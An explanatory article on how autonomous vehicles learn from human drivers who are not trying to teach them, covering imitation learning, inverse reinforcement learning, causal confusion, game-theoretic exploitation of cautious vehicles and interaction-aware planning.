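# How autonomous vehicles learn and stay safe among human drivers who do not teach them

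## Why the drivers around an autonomous vehicle are not its teachers

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is one whose software does all the driving, at least within set areas and conditions. AVs already carry passengers on public roads. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Most of the other vehicles on those roads still have human drivers, and much of driving consists of settling with them who goes first.

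An AV is merging onto a motorway from a slip road that is about to end, and the nearest car in the lane it needs is a little way behind. That car slows slightly. Its driver may be making room for the AV, or may have eased off to read a sign or because of brake lights ahead. The driver may also not have noticed the AV and be about to speed up again. If the AV wrongly treats the slowing as a signal to go, it pulls out in front of someone who is not making room. If it ignores the slowing, the slip road may end before it has merged.

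A driver just behind a merging car can make room by changing lanes, but few do. In *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) examined about 40 hours of recorded traffic at American and German on-ramps. Of roughly 4,100 drivers just behind a merging car, 3.3% changed lanes. The rest stayed in their lane, so any room they made came from changing speed. In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that drivers can announce a merge with a turn signal but have no comparable way to announce that they will yield.

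Software can make this guess well in at least some cases. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a planning program inferred that an approaching car was not yielding and held back until the lane was safe. It had no collisions in 20 simulated on-ramp runs. It is harder to explain how software gets this ability when the people on the road are not trying to teach it.

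### How a vehicle learns to drive

The policy is the part of the software, usually a neural network, that turns what the vehicle observes into steering and acceleration. Engineers train policies in two main ways, which they often combine.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form, in which the data pair each situation with what the human driver did in it. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average difference between its actions and the human's. The data do not include why the driver braked. Another well-known weakness is that small errors lead the policy into situations the recorded drivers never got into, where it has no human actions to copy. This mismatch between the training situations and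 the ones the policy gets itself into is called covariate shift.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number that engineers attach to outcomes. Because the errors include crashes, this training mostly happens in simulation. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 for everything else. This reward leaves out the conventions that other people on the road follow, and the researchers note that a policy with no other guidance may learn to reach its destination in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

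The training data come mostly from the companies' own cars. Waymo relied heavily on manual driving in its early years, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). An automated critic identifies poor driving in those driverless miles, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. The policy also practises in a simulator with rewards and penalties. For a new city, companies usually collect fresh human demonstrations there and train further on them, which *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) calls slow and expensive. Other drivers appear throughout these recordings, but as traffic rather than as demonstrators.

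### What a teacher would do

A cooperative teacher is someone who chooses actions, corrections or explanations in order to help the learner. That is a stronger requirement than being good at the task. Suppose someone wants to convey the idea of an even number by example. The examples 2, 2 and 2 are all correct, but 2, 18 and 202 are far better, because they rule out the mistaken idea that "even" just means "two". Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use this case to introduce a model of teaching by demonstration. A person who is only doing a task favours whatever actions pay best. A person who is showing it picks a course of action j with a probability proportional to

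P(R | j)^α

where P(R | j) is the probability that an observer who saw j would infer the true reward R, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most telling option. The teacher, in other words, has to reason about what the learner will conclude.

In one experiment, 58 participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants (the players) just played, while others (the demonstrators) knew that a partner would watch their moves and then have to apply the lesson on a different grid. The players took efficient routes, while the demonstrators wandered over several safe colours and doubled back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the players. A standard learning algorithm that took no account of teaching inferred the true rewards more accurately from the demonstrators' paths than from the players'.

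When a car behind the AV slows slightly, its driver may be giving way, but several other explanations fit just as well. A driver who wanted to teach the AV would brake early and obviously when giving way, and at some other merge would refuse just as obviously. Even a well-meaning driver would do less of this than the people in the tile game did, because exaggerated moves on a motorway take extra time and can cause a crash, whereas detours in the game had no penalty.

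Teachers also correct a learner's mistakes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes several ways to do this with robots. In DAgger, an expert labels the situations the learner's policy reached with what it should have done, and the policy trains again with those labels added. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky. In HG-DAgger, a person takes over when the policy struggles. Each method addresses covariate shift because the learner is corrected in situations it actually reached.

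*Learning from Mistakes* by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) shows how closely such a teacher has to attend. The expert, a program with complete knowledge of the simulated world, watched a simulated AV and took over if the AV failed for half a second to slow when it should have, if a collision was less than a second away, or if the AV was stuck in dense traffic. The expert then drove for 2.5 seconds while the system recorded the right actions. On real roads, people do this job, such as the test drivers whom AV companies pay to sit behind the wheel. By contrast, when an AV pulls out badly on a motorway, the driver behind brakes, perhaps sounds the horn, and goes round. The AV's recording then contains evidence that something went wrong, but no example of what the AV should have done.

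### What other drivers lack

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) give driving as an example of this problem, since other drivers have no motive to teach a learning agent and may or may not have expertise worth learning. Their experiments put simulated novices among experts.

The drivers around an AV have no motive to teach it, which is easy to underrate because theorists can write that motive into their models. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a model in which the human has an incentive to teach the robot, whereas ordinary models have the human maximise reward in isolation. A driver in a merge has no such incentive. Everybody gains from AVs that drive better, but the gain from one clear lesson is tiny and spread over every road user, while the driver who gives it loses time.

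Good will would not be enough to make a driver a teacher. In Ho and colleagues' model, the teacher has to know what the learner is likely to infer. A driver on the motorway cannot see what the AV has misunderstood, may not realise that it is an AV, and is near it for only seconds. Drivers also vary in skill, and one who follows half a second behind the car in front still gives the AV an example of how a human drives.

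Drivers communicate with each other mainly through how they move their vehicles. Schuler, Quante and colleagues, in *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario*, filmed drivers who met at a narrow point where neither had priority, and found that implicit signals dominated. This works surprisingly well among people, up to a point. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, sat nine pairs of people at linked screens, on a collision course and with no right of way. The participants could not see or hear each other, and each controlled only the speed of a car. Who went first depended largely on the starting positions and speeds. When neither driver had an advantage, the result was close to a coin toss and the conflict took longest to resolve. The pairs collided in 28 of 990 trials, even though they had every chance to read each other's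 driving and clear instructions not to crash. This figure is a poor guide to real crash rates, since the display was a simple view from above and the only penalty for a collision was a 20-second wait.

The same motion can also mean different things to different drivers. In a simulator study, *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics* by Ehrhardt, Merat and Daly (2024), drivers in Germany and the UK agreed that a car on the slip road should preferably slow down. But when the British participants were on the slip road, their expectations of cars in the lane they wanted to join were ambiguous. An AV trying to learn what slowing means there may be looking for a rule that the drivers do not share.

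The closest thing to explicit teaching is feedback sent to the operator. Waymo uses feedback from riders and communities to find driving that needs work. This is useful, but it arrives after the event, so it can't help an AV decide in the moment whether to pull out.

### Willing to teach and willing to give way

Writers on this subject use "cooperative" in two senses. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it means that the human has a reason to help the robot learn. In traffic research, it usually means letting another road user go first. A driver can do either without the other. Someone who drops back at every merge gives way without intending to teach the AV anything. The AV may still learn a bad lesson, because if it met only such drivers, it would learn that a gap always opens. A test driver on a closed course who repeatedly blocks the AV so that engineers can correct its behavior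 is teaching it while refusing to give way.

Even giving way is hard to pin down as a motive. Wang and colleagues borrow a scale from social psychology, social value orientation, which writes a driver's satisfaction as

U = cos(φ) · U_own + sin(φ) · U_other

A driver with an angle φ of 0° cares only about their own progress, and one with an angle of 90° cares only about the other vehicle's. The program estimates the angle from how far each car advances between one moment and the next, so it classifies a driver who advances little while the AV advances a lot as generous, even if that driver only slowed to read a sign.

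Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, add a distinction that helps here. Traits such as aggressiveness or caution are separate from social preferences such as selfishness or altruism, and an aggressive driver need not be a selfish one. They also warn that AVs which count on people to collaborate may compromise safety, while very cautious AVs are exposed to aggressive drivers. For an AV's learning and its safety, four kinds of driver are worth keeping apart:

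- An indifferent driver pursues a trip and treats the AV like any other car.
- An incompetent driver means no harm but misjudges gaps, looks away or reacts late, whoever is in front.
- An exploitative driver expects the AV to brake and uses that to get ahead. This driver wants to avoid a crash as much as anyone, and stops when the trick stops paying.
- A hostile driver wants to obstruct or endanger the AV itself, and will give up time or take risks to do it.

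The same driver may be indifferent, incompetent or exploitative on different days. A single late cut-in could come from any of these kinds of driver, but the differences show up over time. Indifferent drivers provide fairly reliable evidence of how people drive. Incompetent drivers provide examples that the AV's policy should predict but not copy. Exploitative drivers respond to the AV's behaviour, so the evidence they provide changes as the AV does.

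Researchers cannot stage thousands of dangerous encounters on public roads, so much of the evidence comes from simulated traffic. The program that drives the other vehicles, called a traffic model, builds in some assumption about human drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses all four common types. In log replay, the other vehicles repeat recorded paths and do not react to the tested vehicle. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula that keeps each vehicle in its lane and brakes for whatever is ahead. The paper describes IDM traffic as predictable and cooperative, meaning that it gives way. Models trained on human data predict what a human driver would do next and move the vehicles accordingly. In self-play, copies of the policy under training drive the other vehicles.

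Neither these simulated drivers nor real ones set out to teach. What can an AV still learn from them, and how safe is it among them, including those who drive badly or have worked out that it will always brake? An AV's safety does not always depend on how much it has learned. It might predict the driver behind it almost perfectly and still have no way to avoid being hit, while an AV that has learned very little might avoid collisions for a long time by never pulling into a gap in traffic.

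## What a learner can infer from drivers who are not demonstrating

Drivers who are not trying to teach still have goals, such as getting home, keeping a comfortable gap and avoiding a crash. These goals shape how the car moves, so a learner can try to infer them from its movement. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which takes observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes a reward and searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it.

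### From actions back to goals

IRL needs an assumption about how people choose. In the most common version, a driver in situation s takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the driver can expect after taking the action, and β sets how reliably the driver picks the better option. The driver chooses at random when β is zero and almost always does what is best when β is very large. If keeping speed is worth one unit more to a driver than slowing for a merging car, that driver is about 2.7 times as likely to keep speed as to slow when β = 1, and about 20 times as likely when β = 3.

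The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward, such as one for a driver in a hurry and one for a driver who likes a quiet trip. Every action it observes shifts probability towards the rewards that made that action likely. This works without the drivers' cooperation. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a car that learns by observing human drivers as a case where it makes sense to assume that people are just pursuing their own goals.

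This may not narrow down the goals very far. As *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, many rewards are usually consistent with the same behaviour. Some of the ambiguity comes from the formula itself, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability the same. So the learner cannot distinguish a driver who cares strongly but chooses carelessly from one who cares half as much and chooses more carefully.

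On a road, the bigger problem is that the formula depends on things the AV cannot see. The s in Q(s, a) is the situation as the driver sees it. If the driver behind slows for a cyclist hidden from the AV by a van, the slowing looks like generosity. Q also depends on where the driver is going, and someone about to take the next exit slows down for reasons unrelated to the AV.

The formula treats mistakes as random slips that are rarer when they lose more reward. A driver looking at a phone makes a different kind of mistake, because for three seconds nothing the AV does affects how that driver acts, however much the driver wants to avoid a crash. A learner that can explain behavior only through rewards and β will infer that the driver is erratic or doesn't mind crashing.

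Engineers can add each of these unknowns to the model, but then there are more possible explanations each time a car slows, and the learner needs to observe the same driver for longer to separate them. A company can learn very well from millions of recorded merges how often cars slow and what usually follows, but an individual driver's goals stay uncertain because that driver is in view for only a few seconds.

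Drivers also respond to each other, so the value of an action depends on what everyone else is about to do. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) account for this by learning a separate reward for each road user while averaging over the likely actions of the others. One test was a simulated crossroads with four cars, each of which earned 2 points for reaching its destination and lost 4 for a collision. Across three test environments, the method often beat earlier ones by a factor of two or more. But the "expert" drivers were programs trained on a reward the researchers already knew, so there was a correct answer to find. The researchers describe learning the right objectives for real driving as unsolved.

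For the next few seconds of driving, an AV can partly do without knowing other drivers' goals if it predicts their behaviour well. But a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring goals, as Milli and Dragan prove with a small example. This can happen when the model gains accuracy on behaviour that only one goal would produce, where the inference was already certain, and loses accuracy on behaviour that several goals could produce. Slowing slightly at a merge is ambiguous in this way, so a traffic predictor with an excellent average score may still be poor at inferring why a particular driver slowed.

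### When the human gains from being understood

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the human has an incentive to teach because the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, though only the human knows what it is. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

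A motorway driver would bear the burden of teaching an autonomous vehicle without getting the benefit. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore fits better, because it assumes that a person acts as if no robot were watching.

The learner learns less when that assumption holds. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, the paper compares demonstrations chosen to inform the robot with demonstrations that simply collected the most reward. The robot learned more from the informative ones, even though it ran ordinary IRL throughout. The efficient path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. Most motorway driving is similar, because drivers hold a lane for hours and give little evidence of what they would do if someone cut in.

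People behave more informatively when they have a reason to. Ho and colleagues tested 59 participants on a grid with three possible goals. Reaching a goal was enough to reveal which one it was, but participants whose partner would be watching still tended to choose routes that ruled out the other goals early. They did so on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for participants who were just collecting rewards.

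The tendency is not universal, though. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), most of the people who had to teach a game by demonstration played for the highest score, and their results looked like those of people playing alone. If people who are supposed to teach often just do the task, drivers who have no such job are unlikely to be teaching.

### Mistaking driving for teaching

A learner can mistake someone who is simply pursuing a goal for a teacher, or a teacher for someone who is simply pursuing a goal. Milli and Dragan ask which error is worse. In their terms, a literal person pursues the goal directly, and a pedagogic person acts to inform the learner. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

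In one of their examples, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person who may use the grass is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic person who may use it always does, to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that starts from even odds and assumes the person is literal puts the probability that the grass is off limits at two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain of it, since a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If the person was just walking, that certainty is unjustified, because someone who may use the grass would still take the pavement half the time.

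The general result ranks the four pairings whenever human and robot share the same payoff:

pedagogic robot, pedagogic human ≥ literal robot, pedagogic human ≥ literal robot, literal human ≥ pedagogic robot, literal human

A robot that assumes it is being taught is, by definition, the best response to a person who is teaching. A literal robot, which does not assume teaching, does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the teacher adapts to it. The literal robot is also the best response to a person who is not teaching, so the robot that assumes teaching cannot do better with that person. Assuming teaching where there is none therefore gives the worst pairing, while failing to recognize a real teacher loses only some of the benefit.

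Milli and Dragan then ran both robots on data from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues. The literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, though in that case the difference was not significant. Part of the reason is that people vary, and the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those trying to teach. When the researchers simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Using a more accurate model of the mixture did not solve the pedagogic robot's problem.

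The theorem does not strictly apply on a motorway, because the AV and the driver behind it do not share a payoff. But the AV can read too much into a driver's behaviour there just as it can elsewhere, and doing so loses metres of road.

### Counting signals on a slip road

Here is an illustrative calculation, with invented numbers. An AV on a slip road starts with even odds, 1:1, that the driver behind is giving way. A clear signal, such as dropping back early and by a lot, is 9 times likelier if the driver is giving way than if not. An incidental slowing is only 1.5 times likelier. If the observations are independent, each one multiplies the odds:

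odds after n observations = 1 × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

To be more than 99% sure, the AV needs odds above 99:1. Two clear signals give only 81:1, but three give 729:1. Eleven incidental slowings give about 86:1, and twelve give about 130:1. If the AV gets one observation every half second and travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), three signals take 1.5 seconds and about 22 metres of road. Twelve slowings take 6 seconds and 90 metres, which may be longer than the slip road.

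The same numbers show the effects of both errors that Milli and Dragan compare. If the AV treats ordinary slowings as deliberate signals, it is 99.9% sure after three of them and pulls out. The correct odds are only about 3.4:1, or 77%, so in nearly one case in four the driver was not giving way. If the AV instead treats clear signals as ordinary slowings, it waits for twelve of them and uses 90 metres when 22 would have been enough. This second error is slow and could leave the AV stopped at the end of the slip road, but the first risks a collision.

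Assuming that the slowings are independent overstates how much the AV can learn, because twelve slowings by one car often have one cause, such as a queue ahead. In the extreme case, the eleven later slowings add no information to the first, and the AV stays at 60% however long it watches.

### Copying drivers without working out their goals

A learner can also use what it sees without inferring goals. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners looking for rewards on a grid. For the first ten rounds, the learners could watch an expert that was not teaching. One type of learner added a bonus to the value of every action it saw the expert take. It reached the expert's level and stayed there after the expert left. Another type headed for wherever the expert was. When this type had no internal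 map of the grid, it performed worse after the expert left than a comparable learner that had never watched anyone.

The researchers built copying into these learners, whereas a learner trained on reward alone may never pick up an expert's cues. The learners and the expert also got the same rewards in the same places, while an AV and the driver behind it have different goals for the same gap.

Imitation learning is copying on a large scale, and its best-known weakness is covariate shift, the drift into situations missing from the training data. In a classic analysis, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered a task of T decisions and a policy that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. They showed that the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's over the whole task can grow with εT². Intuitively, a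 mistake can happen at any of the T decisions, and after it the policy may be in unfamiliar situations and get all the remaining decisions wrong.

For a policy that errs once in a thousand decisions on its training data (ε = 0.001), the bound over 100 decisions (T = 100) is 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes. At ten decisions a second, that is ten seconds of driving. The bound is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a prediction task that reaches nearly half of it. Each wrong answer in that task corrupts the next, and the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same ε and T.

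Their remedy is DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner has reached. If the policy then errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uεT. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, u is around 1 and the bound is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 mistakes, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

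When the car cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. A car can recover from drifting a little towards the edge of the lane, but if it pulls out in front of another car that does not brake, even a perfect corrector would be too late to help.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Extra laps of human driving did not help the plain imitator, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

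Surrounding drivers cannot provide these labels, because each is deciding what to do in their own car. A label specifies what the learning vehicle should do in the position its own policy has put it in.

The AV could wait until human drivers get into the same position and copy what they do. This will sometimes work, since people also make bad merges and recover. But a policy can make errors that people rarely make, and nobody can arrange for a passing driver to repeat them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) notes that when a learner watches a human driver, it may not be possible to put that person into the dangerous situations the learner meets partway through training. The usual substitute is simulation, where a policy can make its own errors and meet the consequences.

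*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that even willing experts find it hard to give good corrections when control constantly switches between them and the policy. Letting the expert take over for longer avoids the switching, but can move the vehicle far from the situations where the policy needed help.

### How well the classic bounds have held up

The contrast between εT² and εT is still the standard account, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) repeats it. Theorists have shown that the contrast depends heavily on the assumptions.

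More optimistically, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can keep the growth of error linear in T, without querying an expert, if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to what the expert did. The expert must also always do the same thing in the same situation, and the policy must be able to represent the expert exactly. Under these conditions, and without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert does not improve the worst case.

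Traffic meets neither condition. Drivers do different things in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth is in general unavoidable with such experts. Drivers also act on things the AV cannot see, so no policy that runs on the AV's sensors can match them exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) used simulated walking bodies to study learners with less information than their expert. Plain imitation got markedly worse over longer tasks, and DAgger less so. Based on a comparison with Foster and colleagues' results, the paper suggests that the problem comes more from the learner's inability to represent the expert than from a shortage of data. If that also holds for driving, recording more traffic will not solve the problem by itself.

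A more pessimistic result applies to steering and acceleration, which vary continuously rather than being chosen from a few options. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances. The result covers every method that learns only from recorded expert data, including IRL without further practice, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and simple. More elaborate policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, but no policy can if the system itself is unstable.

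They also find that plain imitation avoids the problem when the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations. Ordinary traffic may therefore have an advantage over a careful test driver, because thousands of people who drift, brake late and correct themselves cover more situations than one person who stays in the middle of the lane. The theorem is about a single expert, so it supports this idea only by analogy and does not guarantee it.

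*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examined how many actions a robot should carry out before it looks again. Its experiments suggest that the best number depends only partly on compounding errors. Corrections from an expert changed it only modestly. Whether the expert had acted on the present situation alone or also on what came before mattered more, although compounding errors were important too when there were just 100 demonstrations. Human drivers use the past. For example, someone who saw an indicator flash four seconds ago may be making room for a car that is no longer signalling.

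### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Imitation can also go wrong because a policy learns the wrong reason for an action, which de Haan and colleagues call causal confusion. In their example, a car's camera records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light and the braking almost always occur together in the recordings, a policy can match the driver's actions closely by braking when the light is on, even though braking causes the light. When a pedestrian appears on the road, the light is off, so the policy does not brake. A policy trained without the dashboard in view drives better, despite having less information, because it has to rely on the pedestrian.

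The pattern in the dashboard light thought experiment also occurs in practice. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results from a realistic video game, in which one policy saw the car's recent path and another did not. The policy with the history was better at predicting held-out expert driving. But when it drove, it covered just over half as much distance as the other policy, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread). The likely explanation is that a car's recent actions predict its next one very well, so a policy can learn to repeat them without learning the reasons for them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

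Such shortcuts remain an open challenge, according to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), which points to the finding that planners can get competitive scores from the car's own motion and its navigation instructions alone. A planner that does this has learned almost nothing from the drivers around it, but its score does not show that. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to the architecture, which gives the planning module direct access to the car's own motion, and proposes handling the motion and the scene in separate branches. *CausalDrive* (2026) splits each recorded path into the driver's intention and style, so that the policy learns the two separately. Other teams randomly hide the past motion during training or add reinforcement learning, according to a review of remedies in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*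 (2025).

De Haan and colleagues address this by training a policy that can run on any subset of its inputs, then finding which subset works. They either ask an expert about the situations where policies using different subsets disagree most, or let those policies drive and compare their rewards. Neither method works with a passing driver, because the AV cannot question that person and cannot safely test a bad policy nearby.

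Merging can cause a confusion similar to the one with the dashboard light. When a human driver starts to edge across the line, the car behind often slows in response. Because the slowing and the merge appear together in recordings, a policy may learn that the slowing makes it safe to go. It could then wait at the end of the slip road for the car behind to slow, which would happen only if it started to merge.

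## How self-interested drivers respond to a cautious vehicle

If the car behind slows only once the AV has begun to merge, what the AV can learn depends on its own actions. The drivers around it aren't trying to teach it, but they are learning whether it will let them in, and an AV that usually waits gives them a reason to go first. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how confident a self-interested driver should be in the AV's caution before relying on it.

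### A game of chicken

Suppose an AV and a human driver arrive from opposite directions at a gap wide enough for only one car. Each can go or yield. With the invented payoffs below, this is a game of chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

| | AV yields | AV goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Human goes** | human 3, AV 0 | −100 each |
| **Human yields** | 1 each | human 0, AV 3 |

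When both yield, each still gets 1, because someone goes in the end. If the AV yields with probability p, the human can expect 3p − 100(1 − p) from going and p from yielding. Going is better when

3p − 100(1 − p) > p, which simplifies to 102p > 100

so p has to be above about 98%. A driver who thinks the AV yields 95 times in 100 should wait, since going would lose 2.15 points on average. A driver who is certain that it yields should go every time.

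If the penalty for a crash is only 10 points, the condition becomes 12p > 10 and the threshold falls to about 83%. People will therefore probably start pushing in where a collision would be mild, such as in a slow queue, well before they try it at high speed.

The example leaves out priority rules, which often settle who goes first. A driver who ignores them is likely to be blamed for a crash. It also leaves out people who like to let others through, and the fact that drivers have to guess p, perhaps from a few encounters with cars that might not have been AVs.

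The table also assumes that both choose at the same moment, but real drivers watch each other, which helps whoever commits first. Once the human is visibly in the gap, the AV gets 0 if it stops and −100 if it keeps going, so it stops if it still can.

### The argument that people will exploit caution

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies game theory to pedestrians and AVs. On most streets today, pedestrians give way even where they have priority, because the driver may be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has far more to lose. An AV that reliably stops removes that risk. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball's summary of the argument, extends it to cyclists and to AVs, which could cut in on each other because the other will brake. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball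 as writing that, for the passenger, it would be like "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

The argument holds only if the AV can see the person and stop in time. With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 36 km/h and 75 metres from 108 km/h, so stepping out in front of an AV on a fast road is still very dangerous. But when a driver cuts in front of an AV at a similar speed, the AV only has to lose the difference in speed and drop back, so drivers have an incentive to take advantage of its caution even on motorways.

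People must also be able to tell which cars are AVs. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball states this assumption in the paper, and that a slow rollout would leave people unsure. In the chicken example, if human drivers yield 90% of the time, AVs always yield and nobody can tell them apart, going first is worth the risk only when AVs make up more than 80% of the traffic. If people can recognise an AV, for example by the conspicuous sensors on the roof of a Waymo car, that share doesn't matter.

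HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* reports that Millard-Ball told an interviewer the model is "certainly not a prediction". Cities might respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or by giving more streets to pedestrians. Experiments and road data are needed to show whether drivers actually take advantage of AVs.

### Freezing without being exploited

An AV can also get stuck when nobody is taking advantage of it. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot moving through a crowd classifies every way forward as unsafe. Its planner, the program that chooses its path, predicts each person's movement separately and searches for a route that avoids everywhere they might be. The further ahead it predicts, the larger those areas become, until no route is left.

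The same thing can happen on a slip road. Suppose two cars in the lane are 15 metres apart, and the AV knows each car's speed only to within 1 metre per second. After five seconds, each could be up to 5 metres ahead of or behind its expected position. The AV can then count on only 5 metres of free road between them, roughly its own length.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot can freeze even if it predicts exactly where each person is going, so better prediction alone is not a remedy. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no opening, though they would make one for somebody who approached. Likewise, an AV might predict with certainty that the 15-metre gap will stay at 15 metres if it does nothing. If the AV is 5 metres long and requires 6 metres clear at each end, it needs a 17-metre gap and will never merge, even if the driver behind would have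 dropped back 2 metres as soon as it started to move over.

Trautman's solution was to predict the movements of people and robot together, assuming that each makes some room for the other. In 488 runs in a busy university dining hall, a planner that did not model this mutual adjustment behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did. In one run, a robot whose planner did not assume people would make room hit a wall while avoiding them. Freezing and elaborate detours are therefore not reliably safe either.

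A diner can step aside in an instant, but a driver may need several seconds and a clear lane. A planner that relies on people making room also needs a way to detect when they won't.

### Planning for the driver's reaction

One reply to freezing is to predict what the human will do in response to each move the AV could make. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that does this. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the method as a game with a leader and a follower. The AV leads by choosing its actions u_A, and the human follows with the actions u_H that are best for the human given that choice:

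u_H*(u_A) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_A, u_H)

u_A* = the u_A that maximises R_A(u_A, u_H*(u_A))

R_A is the AV's reward, and R_H is the human's, which is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edge of the lane. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the weights from how people drove in a simulator.

The planner found several ways to influence human drivers. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, and blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. At a crossroads it backed up slightly, which got the other driver to go first. The planner chose these maneuvers because it predicted that drivers would respond to them, and nobody had programmed them as signals.

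The evidence that real drivers respond this way is thin. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov point out in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) that the original test had eight participants, who saw the road from above. The only systematic analysis of their behaviour covered coarse outcomes, such as whether they yielded.

The driver model can also be badly wrong. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) reproduced a model of this kind, learned by inverse reinforcement learning, and ran it on 5,581 lane-change scenarios from recorded motorway traffic. The simulated driver collided or left the road in more than 41% of cases, though no driver in the recordings did either. A planner that relied on this model would often base its choices on reactions that no real driver in the data had.

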